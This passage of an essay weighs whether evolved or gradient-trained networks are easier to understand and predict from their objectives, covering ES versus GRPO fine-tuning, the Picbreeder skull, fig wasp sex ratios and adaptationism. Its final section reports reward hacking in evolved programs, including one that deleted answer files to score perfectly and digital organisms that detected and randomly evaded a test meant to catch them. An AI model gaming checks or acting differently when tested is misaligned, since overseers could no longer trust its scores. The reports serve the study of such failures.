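Even a cruder kind of evolution can follow the gradient. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that uses a single network instead of a population. Each step adds a little random noise to every weight. The program keeps the change if the error does not rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the error rises by ΔU. A larger β makes the program less likely to keep a change that raises the error.

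They proved that as the mutations get smaller, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise that averages out over many runs from the same starting point. A program that never accepts a rise in error also moves downhill on average, but its average speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. Close to any point, the error changes at a nearly constant rate in each direction, so the mutations that survive tend to point downhill. The proof holds for any network architecture, and simulations showed the same match with mutations of ordinary size.

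In this simple case, there is little reason to expect evolution to produce messier internals than gradient descent does. But Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those that also mutate a network's wiring, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

ES also stops behaving like gradient following when its noise is larger. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared ES with a plain gradient follower on invented landscapes with two variables. One landscape was a hill with a hole in place of its summit. When the noise level, σ, was 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, where the reward was lowest, because so many of the noisy copies landed on the high ground around it. When σ was 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as the gradient follower did. In another landscape, ES with strong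 noise crossed a band of zero reward that stopped the gradient follower, because some copies had landed on the far side.

Lehman and colleagues then compared networks of about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid robot walk about equally well. The ES networks withstood random changes to their weights much better than networks from a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and also much better than networks from a genetic algorithm that used the same kind of mutation. This robustness is therefore not a general property of evolved networks.

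Robustness of this kind helps with understanding only indirectly. It makes experiments easier, because a researcher can disturb the network without wrecking it, but the researcher may still not know how the network walks. The example of the hill with the hole matters more for the objective-first argument. ES was maximising the reward averaged over the noise, so someone who predicted from the written reward alone that training would end on high ground would have been wrong.

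### The Picbreeder skull

The most direct comparison of internals favours an evolved network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that people evolved on the website Picbreeder with a copy trained by gradient descent to produce the same output.

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated these to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could breed from it. The site as a whole had no target, so it is an example of open-ended search, meaning evolution that keeps whatever is new or interesting.

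A small neural network drew each picture, one pixel at a time. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, which nobody can display for a language model. A researcher can also see what a single neuron contributes by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there. Some neurons compute a bell curve, which has the same value at x and −x, so one neuron can give a symmetric pattern to all the later neurons that use its output.

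One of the site's best-known pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the copy by rearranging the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it on the skull's pixels for 100,000 steps. They had to rearrange the network because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the original wiring. The copy draws a skull that looks identical to the original.

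The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It contains only 24 distinct internal patterns, and its other neurons pass along copies of these. The gradient-trained copy has fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the face match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues don't report a count for the copy, but they say it has far more distinct patterns than it needs.

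They also ran weight sweeps, in which they moved one weight through a range of values and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the result still looks like a skull. In the gradient-trained copy, the sweeps bend and smear the picture and nearly always break its symmetry. An evolved apple has a weight that only swings the stem, while in its gradient-trained copy a weight that resizes the apple also changes the stem. The published examples were selected to show both methods at their best, but the complete set of sweeps is public.

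Kumar and colleagues call the copy's condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected ways, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesize that networks trained toward a specific objective, typically by gradient descent, tend to develop such representations. The evolved skull network is closer to what they call a unified factored representation, which roughly means that it is modular. Someone who has watched the sweeps can answer what-if questions about the evolved network but has little hope of doing so for the copy.

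Individual neurons are only one way to divide up a layer's activity, so examining them could miss order in the copy. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its main directions of variation. The copy looked slightly better organised, but nowhere near as orderly as the evolved network. They also changed several weights at a time in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the activity is divided up. The evolved network still produced coherent pictures, while the copy produced distorted ones. Networks built from a more standard type of neuron showed the same disorder.

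Their main explanation is the order in which features appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared somewhere between steps 20 and 36, and a rough face came before anything like a skull. Later pictures inherited both. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process required symmetry to come first.

Kumar and colleagues state most of the case's limits. Drawing one picture is a toy task, and they offer their claim about large models as a hypothesis. People did the selecting on Picbreeder, and people tend to like regular, symmetric things, so their choices favoured structure in a way that an automatic score does not. The evolutionary algorithm also started with tiny networks and grew them slowly, which may have helped. Kumar and colleagues expect similar disorder from evolutionary algorithms that optimise for a single fixed objective.

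The test is fairer for gradient descent than for evolution. The target picture came from a tidy network, so a tidy solution was available to gradient descent, which did not find it. But no one had set the skull as a target in Picbreeder. To judge evolution as a way of getting a specified result, researchers would have to run it with the same target.

### The same algorithm with a target

Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley had already done this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They took six pictures that people had found on Picbreeder and made each one the target of an automatic search. They used the site's own algorithm and picture networks, but replaced the human visitor with a score for resemblance to the target. They ran 20 searches per picture, each with a population of 150, ten times Picbreeder's, for up to 30,000 generations.

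| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Original size (neurons, connections) | Runs that reached the target | Size when re-evolved (neurons, connections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6, 5 | 14 of 20 | 19.5, 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7, 7 | 11 of 20 | 20.3, 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10, 16 | 1 of 20 | 18, 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9, 12 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25, 75 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 23, 57 | 0 of 20 | none |

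(The re-evolved sizes are averages over the successful runs.)

The search failed completely on the three hardest pictures. Even on the simplest two, the successful networks were several times the size of the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the use of a target. For about the first seven generations, the eye's ancestors on Picbreeder looked nothing like an eye, so a search that selected for resemblance would have discarded them. Such a search instead favors small local repairs, each of which adds a bit of structure, and the final network is an accumulation of these repairs.

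Woolley and Stanley found evidence that a poor scoring rule did not cause the failures. When they supplied the correct wiring for the simplest picture and let evolution adjust only its five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

A better objection is that the six pictures were lucky finds. Picbreeder's visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, and a wandering search would probably not find any particular one again. Woolley and Stanley accept that the site's algorithm produced the skull only once. The objection weakens the contrast in success rates but not the contrast in size, which is between networks that drew roughly the right picture. However, size is only a rough guide to legibility, and nobody ran weight sweeps on the re-evolved networks in this experiment.

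In these experiments, evolution therefore produced tidy networks when it had no target, and both evolution and gradient descent produced less tidy ones when they had a target. Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits were likewise highly non-modular when the goal never changed. The experiments did not include gradient descent without a fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues say that no established method for it exists. Until someone tests that case, it will be hard to say how much of the skull network's order came from evolution, from the lack of a target, or from the taste of the people choosing images.

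The finding is also awkward for a developer who needs a particular product. The bank can't expect to get a loan model by searching for whatever turns out to be interesting. If it searched without a target, it would also have no written objective function for the other side of the dispute to read.

### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning in language models

Researchers have recently made the comparison on much larger networks by fine-tuning the same language model with ES and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and gradient descent makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

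*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, from January 2026, found that ES scored within about four points of GRPO in seven of eight comparisons on maths and reasoning tasks. In the eighth, a small Llama model reached 15.2% on the Countdown puzzles with ES and 37.6% with GRPO.

The paper's claim about forgetting comes from one Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on Countdown. After about 200 rounds of ES, the model had almost stopped improving on Countdown, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and the paper presents this as the cause.

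Hoy, Wang and Pan (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, April 2026) compared ES with GRPO by training a Qwen model with four billion weights on four tasks. On Countdown, 100 rounds of ES raised accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. The weight changes differed greatly. When the model learned the four tasks one after another, ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. About 88% of GRPO's changes were close to zero, compared with less than 4% for ES. Yet blends of the two finished models in different proportions also performed well, so no region of poor performance lies between them.

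Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Moving the weights in most directions hardly affects the score, so the rewards provide no information about these directions, and each round adds a little noise that later rounds don't correct. The squared distance should then grow as a²dT/N for d weights, T rounds and N copies. The step size a is from their version of the update rule, which standardises the rewards and omits the division by σ.

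Their settings were a = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 rounds per task. For a model with four billion weights, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. Almost all of the movement therefore seems to be drift that has little to do with the task.

The drift did some harm, but less than the January paper might suggest. After training on all four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On a test of instruction following, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. When Hoy and colleagues ran 300 rounds of ES per task instead of 100, the model clearly got worse at the tasks it had learned first.

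In August, Ba and colleagues disputed the January claim. They point out that it rests on a small training set, one model, one training task and one held-out test, which makes it hard to tell a general loss of ability from overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). In their own runs, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other abilities.

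Their results are slightly more mixed than this summary. The accuracy of single answers from their largest model, a Qwen with seven billion weights, fell on four of five held-out tasks, though by no more than 1.1 points. They also accept that ES may preserve abilities better on some tasks than on others. So large changes in the weights do not by themselves cause severe forgetting, and the risk seems to depend on the amount of training and the data.

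Ba and colleagues also reset the smaller ES changes to zero. A cutoff that removed 78% to 93% of the changes, depending on the model, left performance on the trained tasks broadly stable. This could make it easier to find out what ES did to a model, because most of the changes can be ignored. But even if only 7% of the changes remained, a model with seven billion weights could still have several hundred million of them.

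All of these studies measure accuracy, forgetting, or the size and shape of the weight changes, none of which is a measure of interpretability. A GRPO update is smaller and more concentrated, which may make it easier to study, but a small change to a complex system can be as hard to explain as a large one. In a proper test, researchers would try to predict the effects of altering particular parts of two equally accurate versions of a model, one trained with ES and the other with GRPO.

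Even that would compare only the effects of fine-tuning. In the models Ba and colleagues tested, ES changed the weights by 2% to 4% of their overall size, and GRPO by 0.1% or less. Nearly everything inside either version came from the original training by gradient descent.

### How well anyone understands gradient-trained language models

Researchers can trace some of what a language model does, but they are far from explaining a whole model. Kumar and colleagues review several cases. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used a rough rule for adding numbers near 40 to numbers near 50. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it kept track of the board internally. Later analysis showed that the model updated its record of the board using many narrow rules,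 each for a particular arrangement of a few squares.

Kumar and colleagues read such collections as signs of fracture, since one general rule could replace many separate ones. The same cases show that people can find mechanisms in networks nobody designed. But, as with Robby's table, a list of clear rules does not explain how the whole system works. Language models are also hard to understand because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fracture and entanglement are the cause, but they have not shown this.

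Behaviour alone can't show whether newer models are more orderly inside. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but it may have either one general procedure for adding or enough separate ones to cover every case anyone tries. The network that copies the skull image, for example, gets practically every pixel right even though its internals are disorderly.

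Kumar and colleagues collect cases only up to spring 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. The 2026 studies of ES and GRPO do not fill this gap. For now, anyone who distrusts evolved systems because nobody can explain their internals has much the same reason to distrust language models trained by gradient descent.

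## What can be predicted from the objective function alone

People who can't explain the internals of a large trained system still need to predict what it will do. The objective-first argument is that they should study what training rewarded. In the version set out earlier, this works because people wrote the objective function and therefore know it. A stronger version adds a reason to give up on the internals:

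1. The finished internals of a capable system have no short description that a person could use.
2. The things that produced them do have one: the objective function, the architecture (how the parts are arranged before training), the learning rule and the training data.
3. Selection pushes behaviour toward the objective, whatever the internals turn out to be.
4. So the objective predicts more of the system's behaviour than a study of the internals does, and it costs much less to study.

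No single writer seems to defend all of this, but several defend parts of it.

### Who holds which part

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that trained networks can't be summarised. A programmer can use under 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge sits in millions of weights. Some tasks do have a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, no one knows a compact way to judge a position, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve play. Engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not interpret the compressed versions either.

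Lillicrap and Kording attribute most of what such a network contains to the world, which is full of details that no general rule would supply. A system that uses these details has to store them, for example that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that the people holding them are often children or clowns.

This is a good argument against expecting a description to be both short and complete, but an incomplete one is often enough, as it was for the analysts of Thompson's tone circuit. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a rough model of human eye movements might predict them well enough for some practical purpose.

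They also have a different use in mind from the one the objective-first argument requires. Someone who knows a network's loss function (its objective, stated as an error to minimise), its architecture and its learning rule can build variants of it for new problems. This knowledge helps much less in predicting how a particular trained network will respond to an unusual photograph.

Richards, Lillicrap, Kording and many co-authors made a related proposal about brains in the same year. Zenke Lab's *Perspective* (2019), a summary from a co-author's laboratory, describes it as focusing on the three things engineers choose when designing a deep learning system: architecture, objective functions and learning rules. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain optimises many objectives, which differ between regions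 and change as it develops. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) goes furthest. It proposes trying out objectives for a circuit until one closely reproduces how the circuit's connections change, and calls the result complete understanding of the circuit.

*Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which models with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well, so a good match does not single out one objective. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* describes how hard it has been to test which proposed function a real circuit carries out. AI developers don't have to infer the objective, because they wrote it.

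Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that outsiders can hold whoever deploys a system accountable for judging it fit for some purpose, because they can examine that judgement even if they can't follow the code. He thinks people often don't need to know the exact mechanism, just as they deal with human decision-makers without knowing how they decide. Whether the system is valid matters more. If a credit model relied on applicants' clothes, Kroll would reject it however well clothes predicted income, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

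However, Kroll only partly supports the argument. He wants developers to disclose the whole design process, including which alternatives they rejected and why, and auditors to measure what the system does in use. His scheme also fits evolved systems rather badly. The maker of an evolved system can explain its purpose but can say little about why it works one way rather than another, because nobody chose the mechanism.

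The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want an interpretable algorithm as a means to some other goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often achieve that goal in other ways.

Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, called this kind of prediction the design stance, which means assuming that a thing will do what it is for. Someone can set an alarm clock for seven and expect it to ring without knowing whether there is a spring or a chip inside. Dennett extended this to organisms by treating natural selection as the designer. The design stance is easy to use because it ignores the mechanism, but for the same reason it gives no warning when a thing breaks or leaves the conditions it suits. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's toaster example, it gives the right prediction for bread but none for cloth.

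### How many sons a wasp should have

The best evidence that we can predict a system's behaviour from its objective, without knowing its internals, comes from biology. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out what share of a wasp's offspring should be male, taking the objective to be the number of copies of the mother's genes that reach later generations.

In a large population that mates at random, selection favours equal investment in sons and daughters. Many wasps, including those that pollinate figs, do not mate at random. One or a few mated female fig wasps crawl into a fig and lay their eggs there. Their offspring mate inside the fig, and only the mated daughters leave to find new figs. If one mother has the fig to herself, her sons compete only with each other to mate with their sisters, which biologists call local mate competition. She needs just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, and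 every further son takes the place of a daughter who could have founded a new family.

The formula follows from a short calculation. Suppose n mothers share a fig and lay equal numbers of eggs. One mother makes a share x of hers male, while the others choose r. Her success per egg is her daughters plus the matings her sons obtain:

W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

The fraction is her sons' share of all the males in the fig, and the last bracket is the number of females available to them. Selection settles where no mother can do better by departing from what the others do. That happens when x = r and the slope of W with respect to x is zero, which gives

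r = (n − 1) / (2n)

So the predicted share of males is 0 for one mother, 0.25 for two and 0.4 for five, and it approaches one half as more mothers lay eggs in the same fig. The table shows two mothers with 100 eggs each, where one of them lays 25 sons.

| Sons | Daughters | Matings by sons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 47.1 | 137.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 68.9 | 148.9 |
| 25 | 75 | 75.0 | 150.0 |
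| 30 | 70 | 79.1 | 149.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 83.3 | 133.3 |

Inbreeding slightly lowers the predicted proportion of males. In wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. When a mother has mated with a relative, her daughters carry more of her genes than usual, because their father shares some of them. Her sons have no father and are unaffected, so daughters become more valuable to her. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give Hamilton's corrected formula, which multiplies the simple formula by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F is the inbreeding coefficient, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With F = 0.2, two mothers should produce 3/14 males, or 0.21, and five mothers 0.34.

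This calculation doesn't refer to a nervous system. According to *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*, researchers have found that organisms from fig wasps to malaria parasites adjust their sex ratios as the theory predicts. A malaria parasite is a single cell, so it doesn't adjust its sex ratio the way a wasp does.

Even in the best-studied species, biologists know far more about how selection should shape sex ratios than about the mechanisms that produce them. Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues (2011), in *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, write that biologists understand how selection should shape this trait perhaps better than any other, but that knowledge of its genetics lags behind. *Nasonia* mothers, which lay their eggs in other insects, adjust the sex ratio of their offspring as Hamilton's theory predicts.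 In *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation*, researchers looked for the mechanism by letting females lay alongside different numbers of other females and comparing gene activity in their heads. They found no changes in gene activity that accompanied the change in sex ratio.

### How close the wasps come

People often quote round figures for fig wasp sex ratios. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives about 10% males for one mother, 25% for two and 40% for four. Hamilton's simple formula predicts 0%, 25% and 37.5%, which looks like an excellent match.

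Greeff and Kjellberg's review of 36 data sets on 25 species found a poorer fit. The share of males nearly always rose between one mother and two, as predicted, and fell in only two of 33 data sets. But there were fewer males than the corrected formula predicts in 16 of 24 species when two mothers shared a fig, and in 17 of 20 when three did. The average shortfall in the share of males was 0.015 for two mothers and 0.043 for three. No species fitted both the formula's predictions and its assumptions.

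The formula's prediction of zero sons for a lone mother was never meant literally, because she needs sons to fertilise her daughters and chew an exit hole through the fig. Theory doesn't yet predict how many she needs. In 39 species, lone mothers averaged 12% sons.

These averages may also make the wasps look more precise than they are. The theory is about what each mother does, but most studies counted whole broods. A brood could have the right average even if one mother laid too many sons and the other too few.

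Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killed mothers of five species at set times after they entered a fig. Males made up 66% to 70% of the eggs laid in the first hour, but only 14% to 21% of those laid over a whole life. The mothers lay most of their sons first, so anything that cuts egg-laying short, as crowding does, raises the share of males. A mother in a crowded fig would therefore shift her sex ratio in roughly the direction Hamilton predicted without responding to the number of rivals.

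Wang and colleagues tested the two explanations by putting up to 70 mothers of one species into a fig. Hamilton's formula predicts no more than 50% males for any number of mothers, but the share of males among the offspring reached 70%, about the same as in the first hour of laying. A prediction based only on what selection rewards would have been wrong, but one based on the simple rule "sons first" could have been right.

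Greeff and Kjellberg reply that such crowds don't occur in nature, so selection never acted on what wasps do in them. They also point to species in which running out of time doesn't fully explain what mothers do. In two species, a mother laid more sons when other females were present, even though experimenters had prevented those females from producing offspring. Laying sons first may also be an adaptation, since it works quite well in many situations. This is a fair defence of natural selection, but it doesn't help predict what happens in the crowded fig.

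### When an objective predicts well

The wasps suggest that the most important condition for predicting a trait from the objective is that the trait makes a large difference to the score. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a population where every mother lays half sons, a lone mother who lays only 10% sons gains 80% in fitness, so we would expect wasps to lay mostly daughters. Near the best value, small changes barely affect the score. With two mothers and 210 eggs each, the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 keeps at least 99.9% of the best score, so the objective is a poor guide to such fine details.

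Candidates must also differ in the trait and pass the differences on. Pannebakker and colleagues found one region of the *Nasonia* genome associated with sex ratio and three more with weaker associations, so selection can act on it. Evolutionary algorithms easily meet this condition because they copy their candidates, but the right variant may still never appear. Woolley and Stanley's searches had a clear target, the Picbreeder skull. Knowing the objective would have suggested that the searches would produce a skull, but all 20 runs failed to do so.

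Predicting behaviour from the objective function also requires that the mechanism can carry out the best policy. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022), in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, report that *Nasonia* females short of sperm produce too many sons. They can't fertilise the eggs that should have become daughters, however beneficial daughters would be.

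Predicting behavior from the objective also requires a situation that resembles the one in which selection took place. The copy of Kumar and colleagues' skull network was scored on every pixel during training, so it had no untested inputs. Robby did face a situation that selection had not tested, and its score collapsed when walls were added, even though its objective had not changed.

Finally, to predict behaviour from an objective, somebody has to be able to work out which behaviour is best. Hamilton had to find one number for each value of n. Nobody could work out Deep Blue's moves from its objective this way. In difficult domains, we can use an objective to predict results, such as a win, much better than the steps toward them.

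These predictions assume that people have correctly identified the objective function, and a badly chosen function can reward things its designers never intended. They also leave open what goals a system ends up with, since these can differ from what it was selected for. Humans were selected for leaving descendants, for example, but have many other goals.

### The dispute over adaptationism

Biologists have argued about this style of prediction for decades. In a 1979 paper, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. Their best-known example is the basilica of San Marco in Venice, where mosaics fit beautifully into the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. A dome on round arches always leaves such spaces, though a visitor might suppose that the architect made them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin called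 them spandrels and argued that many features of organisms are similar by-products.

They mostly criticized the adaptationists' method. They said adaptationists split an organism into traits, invent a story about the purpose of each one, and replace it with another story when it fails. Adaptationists rarely consider chance, history or the way a body develops, they argued.

Research on fig wasps lends this some support. Greeff and Kjellberg list eleven possible explanations for the shortage of males in shared figs and dismiss only four as unlikely. With so many explanations left, a theory is hard to refute. In some species, the shift toward males in crowded figs could also be a spandrel, a side effect of laying sons first, which in ordinary figs would look the same as a true adjustment.

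The usual reply, which John Maynard Smith made in the late 1970s, is that an optimality model tests a particular guess about what selection favours and what limits the organism, not whether nature is optimal. When the prediction fails, the biologist learns that the guess left something out. On this view Hamilton's inbreeding correction was progress, because it rests on a fact about wasp genetics that can be checked separately. When fig wasp data didn't fit the theory, Hamilton wrote in 1979 that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified".

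The reply works when the model makes predictions that could turn out badly wrong, as Hamilton's numerical predictions could have. It works less well for someone who needs an answer in advance. A biologist can revise the model after a failed prediction, but by the time a bank does the same, it has already rejected the applicants.

One part of the critique is much weaker for AI, because the scoring rule is recorded and nobody has to invent a purpose for an evolved program after the fact. The concern about by-products remains. Idle code builds up in genetic programming even though nothing in the objective function specifies it. An auditor who assumed that every branch of the bank's program helped predict repayment would be making the same mistake as the visitor to San Marco.

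### The objective or the whole training process

Hamilton's prediction of 25% sons depended on facts about wasps as well as the objective "leave as many descendants as possible", although it is usually described as a prediction from selection alone. He needed to know that wasps mate where they hatch, how many mothers share a patch and, for the corrected version, how wasps inherit their sex.

In Kroll's software example, the same is true of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this disparity follows mathematically from the two groups' arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone.

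Suppose, for example, that police later re-arrest 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score, in both groups. If they re-arrest 40% of group A overall and 30% of group B, then half of A and a quarter of B must have high scores. Among 1,000 people in A, 600 are not re-arrested, and 200 of those (one in three) had high scores. Among 1,000 people in B, 700 are not re-arrested, and 100 of those (one in seven) had high scores. We can predict this difference without knowing how the score is computed, but we need the re-arrest rates as well as the requirement that each score correspond to the same re-arrest rate in both groups.

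The learning rule also matters, as it did when Lehman and colleagues' evolution strategy settled in a hole in the fitness landscape. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) describes using neural networks to study the brain. Researchers use the architecture and dataset to separate built-in structure from experience, the objective to explain why a brain region responds to what it does, and the learning rule to study how the region's representations change. Knowing one of these parts can't replace knowing another.

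The defensible claim, then, is that one must know the whole training process. This version loses much of the argument's appeal, which was that the objective is short. The argument's second step assumed that the data also have a short description, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that they do not. A person could look through every image and label in a training set and still not grasp the whole. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) leaves open whether a few summary statistics could stand in for the dataset. A head count and an inbreeding coefficient are nearly enough for a fig, but nobody has comparable statistics for the text that a language model learns from.

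A bank's loan program is probably somewhere in between. An auditor with the scoring rule and a few good tables summarizing the old loan records could predict quite a lot, including which groups the program is likely to treat badly. She could not predict everything, even with every record and every setting of the algorithm. Mitchell specified Robby's whole training process, including the grid and the points for each can, and people still had to watch the robot to learn that it leaves cans behind as markers.

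## Evolved solutions that score well and defeat the purpose

People can know every line of an objective function and still be wrong about what it rewards. This undermines the objective-first argument, which assumes that people know what selection rewards because they wrote the function. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective function in a way that defeats the function's purpose. Reward hacking can happen in the same situations that training scored, so it is a different problem from learning the wrong goal from a sound objective.

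Many of the best examples come from Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked researchers for first-hand accounts of times evolution had surprised them, received 90 and published 32. They chose the most striking stories, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking happens. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected. They also warn that hindsight bias tends to make readers overestimate how predictable the outcomes were.

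### Flaws in the written rule

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced a tall, motionless tower. He then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were very tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Watching them, he saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault swung the foot high into the air.

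A careful reader of the first rule could have predicted the tower, since a tall body has a high centre of gravity before it moves. The second rule was harder to judge, and Krcah, who wrote it to close the first loophole, missed another. The creature's body alone would have given grounds for suspicion, without any study of how it controlled its joints.

GenProg, a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. Someone looking for loopholes in the tests might have predicted this, and anyone who read the program would have seen it.

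In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. The researchers inspected the programs and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave every candidate full marks when they were missing. Nobody could infer this from the phrase "match the correct output", but the evolved program contained the instruction that deleted the files.

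### Flaws in what surrounds the rule

Sometimes the scoring rule is fine and the problem is in the data. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. The score rewarded eating food and penalized eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that the networks could not evolve with the answers built in. Yet the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed, including the objects.

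The researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score well by eating every other item. Looking inside the networks helped reveal this, since a network that ignores the objects can't be learning which ones are poisonous. Reading the objective would not have exposed the problem, because it rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted. They fixed it by randomizing the order of the items.

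The bank could make a similar mistake. Suppose its clerks had added a debt-collection code to the records of borrowers who stopped paying. A program that read only this field would predict repayment almost perfectly in the old records but be useless for new applicants, who have no such code yet. An auditor who read only the scoring rule would have no reason to suspect this problem, but might find it by checking which fields the program used.

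In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, using a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Very large forces overflowed the computer's number storage and were sometimes recorded as zero, and the evolved software was braking hard enough to trigger this. Feldt could not have predicted this from the objective without knowing how his simulator handled very large numbers.

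Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

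Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, but the rates kept rising. Some organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He eventually fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

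This case is a problem for anyone who relies on black-box tests. Ofria's test determined which organisms survived, so it favoured those that looked slow in the test, whether or not they were slow elsewhere. Reading an early organism's code might have revealed the part that responded to the fixed inputs. The later organisms would have been harder to catch this way, because a program that sometimes skips a task at random doesn't look like one built to pass a test.

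In most of these cases, people first noticed an odd result, such as a score that was too good or a strange movement on the screen. Someone who knew the whole setup could often have predicted the failure, but the setup includes details such as the simulator's arithmetic and the order of the training examples. Reading the evolved systems' internals would have exposed many of the failures, although these systems were small.

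### Why selection finds such solutions

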